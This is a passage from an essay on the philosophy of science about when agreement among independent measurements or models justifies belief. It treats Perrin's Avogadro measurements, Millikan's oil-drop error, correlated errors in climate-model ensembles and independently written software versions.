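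Harris argues that a modeller's uncertainty about which room she is in does not rescue the account. That seems too quick, since an unsure modeller can give some probability both to the hypothesis that the two models are adequate and to the rival hypothesis that R depends on the first model's special assumption. Agreement from the second model then counts against the rival. But it also makes it more likely that she is in Room B, where the models would have agreed whether or not R was true.

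Agreement among economic models supports their shared result only if economists have reason to believe that at least one of the models is adequate and that the others do not share an error that leads them to the same answer.

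## Perrin's measurements of Avogadro's number

Philosophers usually turn to physics for a case in which agreement did justify belief. In the early twentieth century, the French physicist Jean Perrin compared thirteen ways of calculating Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a fixed amount of a substance. The results agreed closely, and most of the scientists who still doubted that molecules exist changed their minds.

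In *Brownian Movement and Molecular Reality*, Perrin (1910) defined Avogadro's number, N, as the number of molecules in a gram-molecule, the mass of a substance that, as a gas, fills the same volume as 2 grams of hydrogen at the same temperature and pressure. A gram-molecule of water, for example, weighs 18 grams. Chemists could already work out that a water molecule weighs 18 times as much as a hydrogen atom, but without N they could not give either weight in grams. The modern value of N is 60.2 × 10^22.

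### Weighing molecules with grains of pigment

Perrin's most careful measurement used gamboge, a yellow pigment that forms tiny spheres in water. Grains this small never stop jiggling. This is Brownian motion, which Robert Brown saw in pollen. Perrin supposed that a grain behaves like a very large molecule and has the same average energy of motion as the molecules around it. If so, the grains should thin out with height, as air does, instead of all sinking to the bottom.

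The density of the air halves with about every 6 kilometres of height. For heavier particles, this halving height is shorter, in inverse proportion to their weight. Perrin put grains with a radius of 0.212 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) into a cell a tenth of a millimetre deep and let them settle. He then counted 13,000 of them through a microscope at four levels, 30 micrometres apart. From bottom to top, the counts were in the ratio 100, 47, 22.6 and 12, so they halved roughly every 30 micrometres.

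That distance is 200 million times shorter than for air, so a grain in water must weigh about 200 million times as much as an air molecule. The grain's size and density imply a weight of about 8.2 × 10^-15 grams, after subtracting buoyancy. An air molecule therefore weighs about 4.1 × 10^-23 grams, and a gram-molecule of air, which weighs 29 grams, contains about 70 × 10^22 molecules. The exact formula is

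N = 3RT ln(n₀/n) / [4πa³(Δ − δ)gh]

Here n₀ and n are the counts at two levels a height h apart, a is the radius of a grain, and Δ and δ are the densities of the grain and the water. T is the absolute temperature, R is the gas constant and g is the acceleration due to gravity.

Perrin's result was 70.5 × 10^22, about 17% above the modern value. Because the formula contains the cube of the radius, a radius 5% too small would explain the difference. Perrin had measured the radius in two ways. Counting the grains in a known quantity of gamboge gave 0.212 micrometres, and Stokes's law, which relates the speed of a sinking sphere to its size, gave 0.213. Einstein still suspected that the radius was wrong, because Max Planck had calculated a lower N from the light that hot bodies emit.

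### Thirteen values

Perrin's *Atoms* (1913) ends with a list of thirteen values. The table adds the main assumption behind each.

| Phenomenon | N (× 10^22) | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Viscosity of gases | 62 | Molecules are spheres, and their collisions explain friction in a gas |
| Brownian motion: distribution with height | 68.3 | A grain has the same average energy as a molecule |
| Brownian motion: distance travelled | 68.8 | The same, and Stokes's law |
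| Brownian motion: rotation | 65 | The same, applied to spinning |
| Brownian motion: diffusion | 69 | The same, and Stokes's law |
| Cloudiness of fluids near the critical point | 75 | Chance variations in density scatter light |
| Blueness of the sky | 60 (uncertain) | Air molecules scatter sunlight |
| Light from hot bodies (black-body radiation) | 64 | Planck's theory that matter emits light in separate quanta |
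| Charged droplets in a gas | 68 | Droplets carry whole numbers of one elementary charge |
| Radioactivity: charge of the particles | 62.5 | Each alpha particle carries two elementary charges |
| Radioactivity: helium produced | 64 | Each alpha particle becomes one helium atom |
| Radioactivity: radium lost | 71 | Each disintegrating radium atom emits one alpha particle |
| Radioactivity: energy released | 60 | The heat comes from the motion of the alpha particles |

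Some of these methods, such as the helium calculation, have little in common with counting grains. A gram of radium emits 34 billion alpha particles a second, or about 1.07 × 10^18 a year, and produces 39 cubic millimetres of helium in that year. A gram-molecule of gas fills 22,400 cubic centimetres, so it must contain about 62 × 10^22 atoms. A second experiment, with polonium, gave 65 × 10^22.

### Why the agreement was evidence

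The result of each measurement depends on the number of molecules. If N were twice as large, each molecule would have half the energy at a given temperature, and Perrin's grains would have thinned out by half every 15 micrometres of height instead of every 30. The same volume of helium would contain twice as many atoms, so the particle counters would have registered twice as many arrivals. The result of a derivation in economics does not depend in this way on what real factories are like, which is the contrast Harris draws between instruments and models.

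The procedures also have different likely errors. A mistake about the size of gamboge grains does not affect the volume of helium that radium produces, and a helium leak does not affect the light from a furnace. According to *Towards a Mutually Beneficial Integration of History and Philosophy of Science*, philosophers often say little more than that thirteen independent procedures are unlikely to agree by coincidence. But the details of the procedures matter, because the thirteen are not all independent.

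All four Brownian values depend on the radius of the grains and on the assumption that a grain has the same energy as a molecule. All four radioactivity values are proportional to the same count of alpha particles, so counters that missed a tenth of the particles would have made all four values a tenth too low. Counting flashes on a screen and counting jerks of an electrometer needle gave equal numbers, which made such an error less likely. If we group related methods together, there are about six groups. One relies on a classical theory of colliding spheres and another on Planck's quantum theory, and no known measurement error affects all the groups.

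The agreement was also only approximate. The values range from 60 to 75 and average 66, and eleven of the thirteen are above the modern figure. They were much better evidence for the existence of molecules and the rough size of Avogadro's number than for any exact value.

### Did the methods assume what they were meant to show?

All thirteen calculations assume that matter consists of molecules or atoms. Achinstein (1994), in *Jean Perrin and molecular reality*, therefore asks how Perrin's argument can avoid circularity. A partial answer is that this assumption does not determine the value of Avogadro's number. If it were false, each calculation would still produce a figure, but there would be no obvious reason for the figures to match. A shared assumption contributes to the shared-failure probability s only if it would make the methods agree even when it is false.

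The history of the theory supports this answer, because its predictions had often disagreed with measurements. In the 1820s the chemist Jean-Baptiste Dumas measured the densities of mercury and sulphur vapour, and his results seemed to contradict Avogadro's hypothesis that equal volumes of gas contain equal numbers of molecules. The theory also implied that a gas of smooth, rigid spheres should need 1.67 times as much heat to warm at constant pressure as at constant volume, but experiments gave a ratio of 1.4. In 1860 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell wrote that this "overturns the whole hypothesis", and physicists still had not resolved the problem when Perrin did his work.

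In *The perils of Perrin, in the hands of philosophers*, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen (2008) argues that Perrin's main achievement was to complete the "empirical grounding" of the molecular theory, not to prove that molecules exist. For van Fraassen, a good theory must meet two requirements, which he takes from the mathematician Hermann Weyl. Scientists must be able to determine every important quantity in the theory by measurement, and different measurements of a quantity must agree. These measurements depend on theory. Counting grains is a way to measure N only if we accept the theory that connects the two, just as a pulley with two weights measures mass only if we accept Newton's laws. To guard against circularity, van Fraassen cites a further requirement from the philosopher Clark Glymour, that the same measurements, interpreted with the same assumptions, could have refuted the hypothesis.

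Van Fraassen adds that Perrin assumed that molecules exist and mostly modelled them as hard, elastic balls, although physicists already knew that this model was inadequate. This is a good reason not to treat the agreement as support for the hard-ball model. It does less to weaken the claim that matter comes in countable units, because the methods based on radioactivity and on hot bodies do not use that model.

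Perrin pointed out that scientists can state the results without mentioning molecules. If two formulas both give N, we can set them equal and eliminate N. We can then use the brightness of the yellow light from a furnace of molten iron to predict how fast tiny spheres diffuse in water. Van Fraassen cites this as evidence of how empirical the work was. But anyone who accepts the prediction without believing in molecules has no explanation of why the furnace's brightness and the spheres' diffusion are connected.

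Philosophers also dispute whether the argument needs theory. Nancy Cartwright interpreted it as an inference to the most probable cause of the experimental results. Mayo (1986) replied that scientists can infer such a cause only if they also infer some theoretical laws about how it produces its effects. The calculations in the table support Mayo, since each one uses such a law to derive N from an observation.

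### Schupbach's account of elimination

Schupbach uses Brownian motion to explain what makes a new method worth adding. His account has five conditions:

1. Earlier methods have all given a certain result.
2. The favoured hypothesis explains their agreement, but so does a rival.
3. The two compete, either because they cannot both be true or because accepting the rival leaves the favoured hypothesis with nothing to explain.
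4. The favoured hypothesis makes it nearly certain that a new method will give the result, and the rival makes it nearly certain that it won't.
5. Scientists try the new method and get the result.

Brown first saw the motion in pollen from one plant, *Clarkia pulchella*. This observation did little to support the molecular explanation, because there were many other explanations. Brown and later the physicist Louis Georges Gouy, whose work of 1888 Perrin describes, tested these one at a time, and the motion continued in every test.

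| Rival explanation | Test |
|---|---|
| The unusual shape and size of this pollen | Pollen from other plants |
| A sexual drive in pollen | Other organic materials |
| A vital force in organic matter | Powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx |
| Vibrations from outside | Observation at night in the country instead of near a busy street |
| Currents caused by uneven temperature | A long wait for the temperature to even out |
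| Light from the microscope | A thousandfold reduction in the light |

Suppose that after the pollen experiments a scientist gives the molecular explanation a probability of 0.3 and the vital force 0.4. Other explanations, which also predict motion in minerals, share the remaining 0.3. When the minerals move, the vital force is ruled out and the probability of the molecular explanation rises to 0.3/0.6, or 0.5. If the vital force had started at only 0.04, ruling it out would have raised the molecular explanation from 0.30 to 0.31. Schupbach derives the general result that the gain depends on how plausible the rival was and how well it fitted the earlier evidence. Testing another pollen would have added nothing here, since both explanations predict that it will move.

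Gouy's tests left open the possibility that liquids have some internal agitation unrelated to molecules. This hypothesis predicts motion in every row of the table, but it does not predict that the size of the motion will give nearly the same N as measurements of the helium produced by radium. Perrin's comparison of values could therefore count against it, while more tests like Gouy's could not.

### Objections to the account

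Harris accepts that the account fits Brownian motion but doubts that it is adequate in general. One difficulty is that scientists can eliminate only the rival explanations they think of. Perrin wrote that after Gouy's work "no other cause of the movement could be imagined", but this may reflect the limits of imagination. Biologists who modelled group selection did not at first suspect the migrant-pool assumption, so eliminating the rivals they had in mind would not have helped. Schupbach's proof includes a catch-all for every other explanation, but his conditions do not show how probable the catch-all is.

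Another difficulty is that rival explanations can both be true. If molecules move all suspended particles, minerals will move too, but a vital force might still help move pollen. The experiment with minerals therefore eliminates only the claim that a vital force is the sole cause of the motion. Schupbach recognizes that such explanations are logically consistent and treats them separately, but his fourth condition is plausible only if the rival explanation rules out any other cause.

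The conditions may also be stricter than necessary. By Bayes's theorem, a new result supports a hypothesis whenever the hypothesis makes that result more probable than it would otherwise be. This does not require anything to be nearly certain, or the rival to explain anything. Schupbach's account is still useful for choosing the next experiment.

### A rival that predicts the same result every time

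In the numerical example, the molecular explanation ends with a probability of 0.5, and the surviving rivals together have the other 0.5. If those rivals amount to a shared fault that would produce the motion in every experiment, further experiments of the same kind leave both probabilities unchanged. The 1/s ceiling therefore applies to eliminating rivals as well as to adding models.

For example, someone might propose that even the faintest light sets the grains moving. Gouy reduced the light a thousandfold, but nobody can watch grains in complete darkness, so every direct observation fits this proposal. An indirect test could show whether light or molecular collisions cause the motion. By Stokes's law, Perrin's grains would sink a tenth of a millimetre in about an hour and a half if nothing kept them moving. An experimenter could leave them in the dark for a day and count them as soon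 as the light came on. If light caused the motion, nearly all of them would be at the bottom.

### The charge of the electron

Robert Millikan's measurements of the electron's charge contained a shared error that physicists eventually found. In *On the Elementary Electrical Charge and the Avogadro Constant* (1913), Millikan timed single drops of oil as they fell through air and as an electric field pulled them back up. The drops gained and lost charge by capturing ions, and their charges were always whole-number multiples of one unit.

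To calculate the size of the unit of charge, Millikan needed the viscosity of air, which determines how strongly air resists a moving drop. The calculation uses viscosity twice, first to get the drop's radius from its speed of fall and then to get the electric force, so the calculated charge is proportional to viscosity to the power 1.5. A viscosity 0.4% too low makes every charge 0.6% too low. Measuring more drops could not reveal the error, because it changed every charge by the same proportion. For the same reason, it did not affect the finding that charges are whole-number multiples of one unit.

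Physicists also used X-rays to measure the charge of the electron, a method that did not depend on air. They measured X-ray wavelengths with ruled gratings, then used the wavelengths to find the spacing of atoms in crystals. From the spacing they calculated Avogadro's number, N, and they divided the known charge on a gram-molecule of hydrogen ions by N to get the charge of the electron. The values below come from SciPython's *Measurements of the electron charge over time* (2021).

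| Year | Experimenter | Method | Charge (10^-19 coulombs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1913 | Millikan | Oil drops | 1.592 ± 0.003 |
| 1928 | Wadlund | X-rays | 1.592 ± 0.002 |
| 1929 | Bäcklin | X-rays | 1.599 ± 0.005 |
| 1931 | Bearden | X-rays | 1.603 ± 0.001 |
| 1935 | Bearden | X-rays | 1.6023 ± 0.0002 |
| 1936 | Kellström | Oil drops | 1.607 ± 0.004 |
| 1936 | Bäcklin and Flemberg | Oil drops | 1.585 ± 0.003 |

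The modern value, 1.6022, differs from Millikan's result by more than three times his stated uncertainty. Physicists traced the discrepancy to the viscosity, and better measurements of it brought Millikan's figure close to the X-ray values. A history by the American Institute of Physics attributes most of Millikan's error to the viscosity. In Schupbach's terms, the X-ray method could discriminate between the oil-drop value being correct and its being thrown off by a wrong viscosity, and the X-ray results counted against the oil-drop value.

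But the first X-ray value in the table agrees with Millikan's, although the methods differ and both values were too low. The physicist Richard Feynman suggested that experimenters looked harder for mistakes when their results were far from Millikan's, so published values rose only gradually. The evidence for this is limited. SciPython finds only two experiments without oil drops that seem tied to Millikan's low value, and the uncertainty of one of them includes the modern value. By 1931 the X-ray results had reached 1.603. Still, if experimenters do check unexpected results more strictly than expected ones, their published values can agree even when their instruments share no source of error.

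## Climate models that agree

Nobody can measure the climate of 2100, so climate scientists can't check their projections of it the way physicists could check Millikan's oil-drop results against X-ray measurements. They rely on computer models instead, and often treat agreement among them as a reason for confidence. A climate model divides the atmosphere and oceans into boxes and calculates how heat, air and water move between them. Most clouds and many ocean eddies are smaller than the boxes, so modellers represent their effects with approximate formulas.

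An ensemble is a set of model runs that scientists analyse together. In a large ensemble, every run uses the same model but starts from slightly different conditions. Weather is chaotic, so the runs soon have warm and cool decades at different times. Averaging them removes most of this natural variability and leaves the forced response, the change caused by greenhouse gases and other outside influences. A multi-model ensemble combines models from different research centres. The best known come from the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), in which centres run their models with the same history of greenhouse gases, volcanic eruptions and other influences. CMIP3, CMIP5 and CMIP6 are successive rounds of the project.

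All runs of one climate model share its assumptions, so only an ensemble of different models can test whether a result is structurally robust. *On the Number of Effective Climate Models* (Pennell and Reichler 2010) reports that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change based most projections in its 2007 report on simple averages across models. Averaging makes sense if the models' errors are independent and tend to cancel. Pirtle and colleagues (2010) pointed out that modellers were often more confident in results when models agreed, although the field had no systematic way to assess the models' independence.

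### Lloyd and Parker

The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd, in papers from 2009 and 2015, argued that agreement among climate models can confirm the mechanism they share. She starts from Weisberg's account, taking the common core to be the process by which greenhouse gases warm the planet and the variable parts to be the different treatments of clouds, oceans and so on. Models that differ in these ways all reproduce twentieth-century warming.

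Lloyd points to evidence that Levins's niche models lacked. Each climate model fits observations of many quantities, and a model that fits both rainfall and ocean temperature has more support than one that fits only rainfall. Scientists have also tested many of the models' parts separately, for instance by comparing a formula for clouds with measurements of clouds. The parts that differ between models are therefore not arbitrary falsehoods like Krugman's melting shipments. Because these tests supply data, Lloyd's argument largely avoids the charge of confirmation without data.

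In *When Climate Models Agree* (2011), Wendy Parker asked whether agreement among models supports predictions about the future, and called her findings "disappointing". She considered arguments about truth, confidence and security. The argument about truth is a weaker form of the inference Orzack and Sober accepted, since it requires only that at least one model is probably right about the hypothesis. But nobody designed the CMIP ensembles to include a correct model or to cover the plausible alternatives. Centres contributed the models they had, and there has been little time to test whether long-term predictions succeed.

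Agreement among climate models should raise confidence significantly if its likelihood ratio is high, but scientists cannot assume that it is, because the models share simplifications and known errors. The security argument holds that a claim to have evidence is safer if it would survive the failure of some of its assumptions. Models that all depend on the same doubtful assumption do not protect the claim against the failure of that assumption.

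Lloyd and Parker disagree less than they seem to. Lloyd mainly defends the models and their shared mechanism, using evidence beyond their agreement, while Parker asks how much agreement supports a particular prediction. Someone can accept that greenhouse gases cause warming in the way the models represent and still doubt a prediction about rainfall in 2080 on which all the models agree.

### Shared code and shared errors

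Many climate models have common ancestors. Reto Knutti and colleagues reported in *Climate model genealogy* (2013) that most CMIP5 models had strong ties to their predecessors, and that some also shared ideas and code with other models. In *Climate Model Code Genealogy and Its Relation to Climate Feedbacks and Sensitivity* (2023), Kuma and colleagues traced the ancestry of 167 models, mainly through their atmosphere code, and found 12 main families. Of the 167 models, 114 had taken part in CMIP.

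An average that counts every model equally gives more weight to families with many models. A supplement by Kuma, Bender and Jönsson (2022) lists 3 entries from the CCM family in CMIP3, 17 in CMIP5 and 32 in CMIP6. Models in the same family often respond to greenhouse gases in similar ways. When Kuma and colleagues adjusted the weights for ancestry, CMIP5 and CMIP6 differed less in climate sensitivity, which is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Part of the apparent change between the two generations therefore came from differences in how many entries each family had.

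Brands, in *Common error patterns in the regional atmospheric circulation*, found that models with similar atmospheric components make similar errors in regional weather patterns. But RealClimate (2018), a blog by climate scientists, pointed out that models with separate ancestry can still share errors.

Pennell and Reichler therefore measured errors directly. They compared 24 CMIP3 models with observations of 35 quantities, such as rainfall and surface temperature, from 1979 to 1999. For each model and quantity, they mapped where the model was too high or too low. The average correlation between two models' maps ranged from about 0.2 to 0.6, depending on the quantity, whereas independent errors would give a correlation near zero.

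A standard formula shows how much such correlations matter. Suppose the errors of n models average zero in the long run and have the same variance, σ², and each pair has correlation ρ. The error of the ensemble average then has variance

σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n

With independent errors, the variance would be σ²/n. The correlated ensemble is therefore only as accurate as a smaller independent one, whose size is the effective number of models:

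effective number = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.3, 30 models count as 30/9.7, or about 3.

| Models in the ensemble | Effective number, ρ = 0.1 | Effective number, ρ = 0.3 | Effective number, ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 30 | 7.7 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

The effective number of independent models never exceeds 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the models' errors. If each model's error is typically 1°C, the average of 30 independent models would have a typical error of 0.18°C. With ρ = 0.3, the typical error is 0.57°C, and adding more models cannot bring it below 0.55°C.

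This limit resembles the 1/s ceiling, but ρ measures how strongly the models' errors correlate, not the probability of a shared failure. Models with a low average correlation can still share one serious fault.

Pennell and Reichler used different measures of the effective number of models, one of which gave only three or four for the 24 models. After they removed the error pattern common to the whole ensemble, their two methods gave about 7.5 and 9. Nine pairs of models were still significantly alike, and each pair came from the same centre or shared code. The researchers estimated that a twenty-fifth model would add 1% to 1.5% to the information in the ensemble, compared with about 4% if the models were independent.

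The number of effectively independent models depends heavily on how independence is defined. When all the correlations are equal, one of Pennell and Reichler's measures in effect replaces ρ with ρ² in the formula, so 30 models with ρ = 0.3 would count as about 8 instead of 3. Annan and Hargreaves (2017) complained that climate scientists often mention independence but rarely define it. These figures describe errors in the average climate of recent decades, and errors in projected trends may be more or less correlated.

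### The tropical Pacific discrepancy

The tropical Pacific provides an example of a shared error in a trend. Trade winds push warm surface water west towards Indonesia, and cold water rises along the equator in the east, forming the "cold tongue". The temperature difference between west and east helps drive winds and rainfall across much of the world.

Theorists disagreed about how greenhouse gases would change this contrast. In 1995 Thomas Knutson and Syukuro Manabe argued that it should weaken. A degree of warming increases evaporation more where the water is already warm, so cold water must warm more to lose the same extra heat. Amy Clement and colleagues replied in 1996 that cold water rising from below should limit warming in the east and so strengthen the contrast.

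Most climate models simulated a weaker contrast, but the observed contrast has grown stronger. *Confronting Earth System Model trends with observations* (Simpson, Shaw and colleagues, 2025) examined 495 runs for 1979 to 2023. Only one showed as much strengthening as the average of 200 observational estimates, and only 20 exceeded the lowest estimate.

The mismatch also appears over a longer period. *Persistent Discrepancies between Observed and Modeled Trends in the Tropical Pacific Ocean* (Seager, Henderson and Cane, 2022) compared 511 model runs with five reconstructions of sea temperature from 1958 to 2018. It measured the temperature contrast between west and east, and between the equator and the waters just north and south of it. No run matched the size of the changes in two of the reconstructions, and only a handful matched the other three. According to State of the Planet, a news site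 of Columbia University's climate school, the typical model warmed the cold tongue by at least 0.8°C over six decades, at least twice the observed warming.

Seager and colleagues blame errors the models share in the average state of the Pacific. The simulated cold tongue is too large, and many models have a belt of heavy rain on each side of the equator, where the real ocean mainly has one to the north. The air over the simulated cold tongue is also too humid and the winds too weak, so a degree of warming adds too little evaporation. Suppose, roughly, that the extra evaporation per degree is proportional to wind speed multiplied by the dryness of the air, which is 1 minus relative humidity. With a wind of 6 metres per second and 80% humidity, the product is 1.2. With 5 metres per second and 85% humidity, it is 0.75, so the water has to warm 60% more to lose the same heat.

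In 2019 Seager and colleagues tested this explanation with a much simpler model of the ocean and atmosphere. The model reproduced the observed trend when they gave it the observed average conditions, and the CMIP5 trend when they gave it the average conditions from the CMIP5 models. This test changes the suspected assumption and keeps the rest of the model, as replacing the migrant pool does in a group selection model.

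Other researchers propose different shared faults. Kang, Putrasahan and colleagues (2026), in *Km-scale coupled simulation and model–observation SST trend discrepancy*, ran a model with grid boxes 5 kilometres wide in the ocean and 10 in the atmosphere. Boxes this small let the model simulate ocean eddies, swirling currents a few tens of kilometres across that most CMIP models represent with a formula. The run reproduced the observed cooling in both the southeastern tropical Pacific and the Southern Ocean. In the simulation, eddies carried less heat towards Antarctica as the climate changed, so part of the Southern Ocean cooled. Winds carried the cooling north, where it produced more low cloud off Peru and Chile. The cloud reflected sunlight and cooled the water further, a feedback that is too weak in most CMIP models.

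Kang and colleagues have only one such run and acknowledge that chance could have contributed to its success. Fewer than ten of 714 conventional runs matched the combined cooling in two of the observational records, so a match by chance would be unusual. But a finer grid is not enough by itself. Kang and colleagues cite a comparison of seven higher-resolution models that found no consistent improvement, perhaps because some of the ocean grids were still too coarse to resolve eddies.

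Lin and Watanabe (2026), in *North Atlantic influence reconciling model-observation discrepancy in the tropical Pacific warming pattern*, examine whether the North Atlantic helps explain the mismatch. In observations, slow warming of the North Atlantic goes with a stronger Pacific contrast. In the Japanese model MIROC6, the same Atlantic warming tends to weaken the contrast, and nine other models have a similar bias. Virtually none of MIROC6's 50 runs reproduced the observed strengthening. Replacing the simulated Atlantic-related pattern with the observed one raised the estimated chance of a match to 3%, and also removing a second suspected bias raised it to 14%. Lin and Watanabe corrected the model's output, not its physics, so their results estimate how much the biases could explain but don't show how to fix them.

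### Natural variability as a rival explanation

The real world has had only one history, which need not resemble the average of many model runs. The strengthening could be a natural fluctuation that hid a forced weakening, in which case the models might be right about the effect of greenhouse gases. Two studies in 2020, one led by Masahiro Watanabe and one by Dirk Olonscheck, found that the observed trend was within the range of simulations when they included more runs. *Accounting for Pacific climate variability increases projected global warming* also finds a few CMIP6 runs that match the observed trend from 1970 to 2022. But it averages over the region within 20 degrees of the equator, while the mismatch Seager and colleagues describe is greatest in a narrow strip along the equator.

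If a natural fluctuation has been holding down temperatures in the eastern Pacific, it should eventually reverse and add to global warming. If the strengthening is a forced response, it may last longer. Seager told Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory that the discrepancy had grown over 27 years instead of shrinking.

Most of the recent studies find that natural variability is not enough to explain the differences between models and observations. *Systematic climate model biases* compares 16 large ensembles with observations from 1979 to 2020 and finds a less than 5% probability that simulated variability explains the differences. Some of the differences occur in regions where temperatures vary little from decade to decade, which makes a natural explanation less plausible there.

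Natural variability could still explain the mismatch between models and observations if the models simulate too little of it. Planton, Vialard and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Variability Insufficient to Explain Recent Equatorial Pacific Trends*, found that they do, partly because the models rarely produce extreme El Niño events, in which the Pacific contrast nearly disappears. Correcting for this raised the proportion of runs that matched the observations from under 1% to only about 5%.

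Byrne, Seager and Smerdon (2026), in *CMIP6 models cannot capture long-term forced changes in the tropical Pacific*, addressed the objection that the result depends on the choice of years by examining every period of at least twenty years between 1870 and 2024, using 337 runs of 14 models. Models that matched the long-term strengthening did so only because they had too much natural variability, which sometimes outweighed a forced weakening. This is compatible with Planton and colleagues' finding, since a few models can vary too much even if most vary too little.

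Another approach is to separate the forced and natural parts of the observed record statistically. Jnglin Wills, Deser and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution of Pacific trend discrepancies*, compared methods of doing this. The methods that relied most on climate model simulations attributed the discrepancy mainly to natural variability, while those that relied less on them attributed it mainly to an error in the forced response. A method that takes its pattern of the forced response from faulty simulations may classify anything that doesn't fit the pattern as natural. Jnglin Wills and colleagues therefore give more weight to the methods that rely less on simulations, although those methods produce noisier estimates.

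The question was still open in July 2026, when *Disentangling Forced and Internal Climate Variability in Single Realizations* (2026) described it as debated and introduced another statistical method whose results point to natural variability. Watanabe seems to have changed his position, since he and Lin now conclude that natural variability in the Pacific cannot explain the discrepancy alone. The evidence favours a shared error in the forced response, probably with some natural contribution, but researchers have not agreed on its cause. The studies that support this conclusion are not independent of each other either, because most use overlapping sets of CMIP6 runs and sea temperature records that draw on many of the same measurements.

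### Why agreement about human-caused warming is different

The same models agree that human emissions have warmed the planet. The Pacific discrepancy does little to undermine that conclusion, because much of the evidence comes from outside the ensemble. Laboratory experiments have shown since the nineteenth century that carbon dioxide absorbs infrared radiation, and satellites can detect the absorption from space. The pattern of warming also helps identify the cause. Observations show that the lower atmosphere has warmed while the stratosphere above it has cooled, as expected from extra carbon dioxide, whereas a brighter sun would have warmed both.

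Models also passed tests that they could have failed. Simpson and colleagues report that even the coarse models of the 1970s and 1980s correctly predicted the rise in global temperature, with extra warming over land and in the Arctic. Early satellite and balloon records showed little warming in the lower atmosphere, which seemed to contradict the models. Much of this disagreement disappeared as scientists improved the records, although most models still simulate too much warming in the tropical atmosphere.

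| Result on which most models agree | Support from outside the ensemble | Observations |
|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse gases warm the planet | Measurements of infrared absorption | Long-term warming close to that in most models |
| The stratosphere cools as the surface warms | Physics of how gases emit radiation | Cooling |
| The tropical atmosphere warms faster than the surface | Physics of rising moist air | Warming, but less than in most models |
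| The Pacific contrast weakens | Theories that point in opposite directions | Strengthening |

Outside evidence of this kind lowers the shared-failure probability, s. Suppose s is 0.01 for the claim that greenhouse gases cause warming, but 0.4 for the Pacific contrast, because theorists disagreed about its direction. Agreement among the models can then multiply the odds of the first claim by at most 100 and the odds of the second by at most 2.5. These values are illustrative, but they show why the same models can be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another.

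The outside evidence is stronger for the cause of the warming than for its exact amount. Model runs with more warming in the eastern Pacific also tend to have more global warming, so an error in the Pacific can affect the global figure. Simpson and colleagues think this has probably made the models warm too much. In Kang and colleagues' run, which reproduced the Pacific cooling, the planet warmed by 0.56°C over 35 years, close to the observed amount.

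Even a match with observations can come from errors that cancel. In CMIP5, only runs with too much global warming lost as much Arctic sea ice as observers recorded. These runs lost too little ice for each degree of warming.

The Pacific is not typical, however. Simpson and colleagues reviewed 27 comparisons between models and observed trends, and counted ten successes, seven partial successes, six discrepancies and four uncertain cases. They warn that discrepancies are probably easier to publish than successes, and that anyone who checks enough regions and quantities will find some discrepancies by chance. The Pacific case shows that dozens of models can share a serious error, but not how often they do.

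### Whether models can agree as experiments do

Eric Winsberg distinguishes strong from weak agreement by what each new result rules out. In *What does robustness teach us in climate science* (2021), he argues that an explanatory account of robustness, like Schupbach's, suits climate science best. His *Rebooting Robustness in Climate Science* applies the idea to climate sensitivity, which scientists estimate from both simulations and real-world data. Ryan O'Loughlin wrote in 2021 that Winsberg made a convincing case for applying Schupbach's account to climate models.

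In the Pacific simulations, for example, the models may have agreed on a weaker contrast because greenhouse gases really do weaken it, or because the models' boxes were too coarse. Another model with coarse boxes would not have helped decide between these explanations, but Kang and colleagues' model did, and its result counted against the first. Harris's objection still applies when models have incompatible assumptions, since they cannot all represent the same ocean adequately. A climate scientist can avoid the objection by asking only whether a particular assumption produced the result, but the conclusion is then about the models, and applying it to the real ocean requires further evidence.

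In *The Unity of Robustness*, Corey Dethier argues more generally that agreement among models confirms a hypothesis under the same conditions as agreement among experiments, and to a degree that depends on the same factors. The mesosome case supports part of this, because it shows that experiments can share an error just as models can. Harris's contrast between scales and economic models counts against it, but climate models fall between the two. Scientists have tested the models and their parts against measurements, which gives their results a connection to the world that Krugman's model mostly lacked. The strength of that connection varies with the question, as the difference between global temperature and the Pacific contrast shows.

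In a separate paper on climate models, Dethier accepts much of Parker's pessimism but attributes the problem to relying on agreement, not to the models themselves. Climate scientists often ask whether a quantity will fall within some range. Suppose a scientist is 90% sure that warming will be between 2°C and 4°C, and then every model gives 3.95°C. The models all agree with the hypothesis, yet the scientist should now be less sure of it, because the true value would be above 4°C if the models were even slightly too low. Reporting only that the models agree leaves out their estimates, so Dethier expects other ways of using the same models to be more informative.

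Dethier thinks agreement is a better guide when the hypotheses exclude each other. The Pacific contrast cannot both strengthen and weaken, yet most models simulated the wrong direction of change over the past four decades. If the cause was a shared error in the forced response, choosing between exclusive hypotheses would not have exposed it.

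## Independently written programs and separately trained language models

Climate models can share errors because their developers share code. Computer scientists have studied a simpler case, N-version programming, in which separate teams each write a program for the same task and share only its specification. The programs run on the same inputs, and if their outputs differ, the system uses the majority answer.

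If such programs fail independently, the chance that several fail at once shrinks as fast as in Wimsatt's formula for parallel routes. Supporters therefore hoped to build highly reliable systems from ordinary programs, and one suggestion was that hobbyists could supply them by mail order. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 used a pair of programs to control its slats and flaps, and Swedish State Railways used a pair to control signals around Gothenburg. If the two programs disagreed, the aircraft's system disconnected and the railway's signals turned red, but these precautions would not help if both programs made the same mistake.

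### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students wrote 27 programs, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each program had to read simulated radar echoes and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another, and Knight and Leveson had rewritten the specification to remove ambiguities that an earlier experiment had revealed. Every program first had to pass a different set of 200 random test cases, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them.

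Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million random cases and compared the outputs with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. The students' programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed in 0.07% of cases. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have been expected to fail together in about 126 cases, and three or more probably in none. Instead, two or more failed together in 1,255 cases, and three or more in 704. In two cases, eight programs failed together. The count of 1,255 is about 100 standard deviations above the expected number, so Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence.

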